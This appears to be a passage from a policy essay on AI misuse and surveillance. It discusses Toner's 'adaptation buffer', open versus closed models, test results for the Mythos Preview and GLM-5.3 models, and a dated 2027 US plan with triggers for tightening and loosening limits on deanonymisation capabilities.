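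In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts most of their premises but rejects the conclusion. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. She calls training the best model a "frontier target", which a government can track by watching a few enormous computing clusters. Misuse usually involves a "fixed-capability target", such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, and more people can reach it every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

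Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recommends governing AI sector by sector instead. Automated intelligence work adds a further problem, because a government that tried to find everyone running a forbidden model would need the kind of surveillance that the rule was meant to prevent.

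Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and the freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Short delays before open release lengthen the buffer, as does forecasting, for example through uplift studies. The delays extend the useful window by increasing the lag, and the forecasts extend it by reducing the time to notice, so preparation starts earlier.

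Toner acknowledges that this may not work. Several threats might arrive together, or the defences might be too hard to build in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, which would eliminate the buffer and any window calculated from release dates.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader version of the idea. It argues that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Adaptation means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage afterwards. For example, a reporter can avoid being traced by turning off location sharing on a phone, a newspaper can defend its sources by meeting them without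 phones, and a city can remedy a leak of home addresses by paying for people to move.

Mythos Preview was an early trial of the buffer. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. When GLM-5.3 came out, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attacks. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it sells a competing product, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 useful to attackers. For about $1,000 each, the model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The months of preparation helped, but part of that benefit can be lost when fixes reach users slowly.

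Advocates of open models think critics exaggerate the danger. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By late October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities, Lambert still largely stood by the claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly software overhaul to come. Lambert argues that exploiting a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone using the Firefox flaw, for example, must also get the victim to visit a malicious website.

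That argument doesn't apply well to surveillance, where finding the information is often the last hard step. A violent former partner who learns an address needs no further technology to do harm. There is also no equivalent of a software patch for ten years of forum posts.

Open models do have benefits, though. AISI notes that people can host them privately and return no data to the developer. A newsroom investigating a ministry could search documents without leaving a record of its queries with an AI company, a degree of privacy that no access tier can offer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) how farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model on a phone that has no signal. It also reports that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. But nobody can undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

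Toner's approach suits automated intelligence better than an attempt at permanent restriction, but adaptation also has to include deleting data. Being careful from now on does little for someone whose old posts and movements are already in other people's files. Deletion needs laws on data brokers as well as advice to individuals. The advice is still worth giving early. Five trainers who each taught ten people a day could reach 2,500 reporters in 50 working days, roughly the time an executive framework would leave.

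### A plan for 2027

The plan below is for the United States, where many of the main providers are based. Work begins in January 2027.

| Deadline | Step | Who acts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Cap searches for named people, remove ready-made tools for identifying them, and start sharing incident reports | Providers | 31 July, unless renewed with published reasons |
| 31 January | Add audits of use to the internal standards due that day under the September accord | Providers that signed it | When a law replaces it |
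| 31 January | Introduce bills on bulk data, agency logs, incident reports and powers to restrict models | Members of Congress and state legislators | No end date |
| 31 January | Begin training and warnings for likely targets | Press groups, lawyers' associations and providers | Yearly review |
| 28 February | Run the threshold test on the best closed and open-weight models and publish the scores | A civilian testing body | Repeat within two weeks of each major release |
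| 15 March | Order agencies to register their AI systems and log each search, before the current Section 702 approvals run out | The president | When a law replaces it |
| 31 March | Add intelligence tasks to the framework for covered models and publish the criteria | The president and agencies | 30 September, unless renewed with published reasons |
| 30 June | Finish the first audits of use | Independent auditors | Second sample by 31 October |
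| 31 December | Bring the new laws into force | Congress and state legislatures | Full review after three years |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would be a sensible choice to run the test. It has already published an assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified. Testing at each release matters because quarterly testing would catch a new capability about six weeks late on average.

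The December deadline is optimistic. If the federal bills stall, states could still pass their own limits on selling location data, as Maryland and Oregon have. The other steps don't depend on Congress, but a later president could cancel the orders and companies could drop their promises. Some legislators may lose interest once temporary measures are in place, which is another reason to give those measures end dates.

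The technology may move faster or slower than expected, so the plan needs triggers as well as fixed dates. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A closed system identifies 60% of account owners under the conditions of the threshold test, or 30% for less than 50 cents an account | Cut the vetted tier's monthly limit from 100 people to 25 for 90 days |
| Two providers report overlapping targets within 30 days | Warn all providers and suspend the accounts involved until staff have reviewed them |
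| An audit finds that one vetted account in ten broke its registered purpose | Stop new approvals for that group for 30 days and recheck existing ones |
| An open-weight model passes the same test twice | End the matching restriction on closed models within 30 days |
| A quarter of freelance reporters wait more than 14 days for a decision | Give those still waiting provisional access |
| A renewal date passes without published reasons | End the restriction that day |

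Under these rules, restrictions loosen automatically, while tighter limits last only 90 days unless someone justifies them again. The rules are designed to favor loosening because officials and large companies can benefit from a restriction and may find reasons to keep it. The rules for licensing imaging satellites work similarly. Limits on selling personal data are an exception and should not loosen with the market.

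Two passes are necessary because test scores vary between runs, as they did in the deanonymisation experiments. A model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold will pass one test about half the time and two independent tests about a quarter of the time, so requiring two passes makes it less likely that one lucky result will end a restriction. It also means a short delay in lifting the restriction when a model really has caught up.

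Suppose a closed model with a new ability to join records is released on 1 April. The testing body publishes its result on 15 April, and providers apply the tighter limit on 1 May. If an equivalent open-weight model appears 6.5 months after the release, in mid-October, the limit will have been useful for five and a half months, as long as someone renews it for another 90 days at the end of July. If the providers had taken two months to notice the new ability and another month to act, the limit would have been useful for three and a half months.

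### Acting too early and acting too late

A limit that comes too early or stays too long mostly wastes honest people's time. If a cap on searches took 2,000 reporters and researchers two hours a month each in paperwork and waiting, it would use 14,000 hours over a useful window of 3.5 months. If it prevented 50 people from being tracked down, that would be 280 hours for each person protected, which many people would think worthwhile. If the cap then stayed for a year after an open-weight model had caught up, it would use another 48,000 hours and might protect only five people, at 9,600 hours each. All these numbers are invented, but a regulator could estimate real ones from approval times and incident reports.

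Some harms of acting early can't be measured in hours. A reporter may drop a story, or a small company may never start because a rival already has government approval. Alarming predictions that don't come true also reduce trust, so people may pay less attention to the next warning. Lambert collected examples of alarming language about Mythos, including a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got it.

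The damage from acting late is harder to repair than the damage from acting early. A provider can lift a quota in a day, but nobody can take back an address from a stalker or a source's name from a security service. Delay also gives agencies time to build routines around unlogged systems and brokers time to sell more copies of their files. A late limit on data still helps, because those copies go out of date.

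Quotas are easy to reverse, so providers can adopt them on fairly weak evidence as long as they really end on the date set. Agency logs are even easier to justify, because if the fears prove exaggerated, the government will have paid only for some storage and a few inspectors. Limits on brokers cost more, but more records become impossible to recall with each month of delay. A ban on publishing open-weight models would need much stronger evidence than any of these, because it would immediately take private tools away from newsrooms, and Moonshot and Z.ai could go on publishing weights in China.
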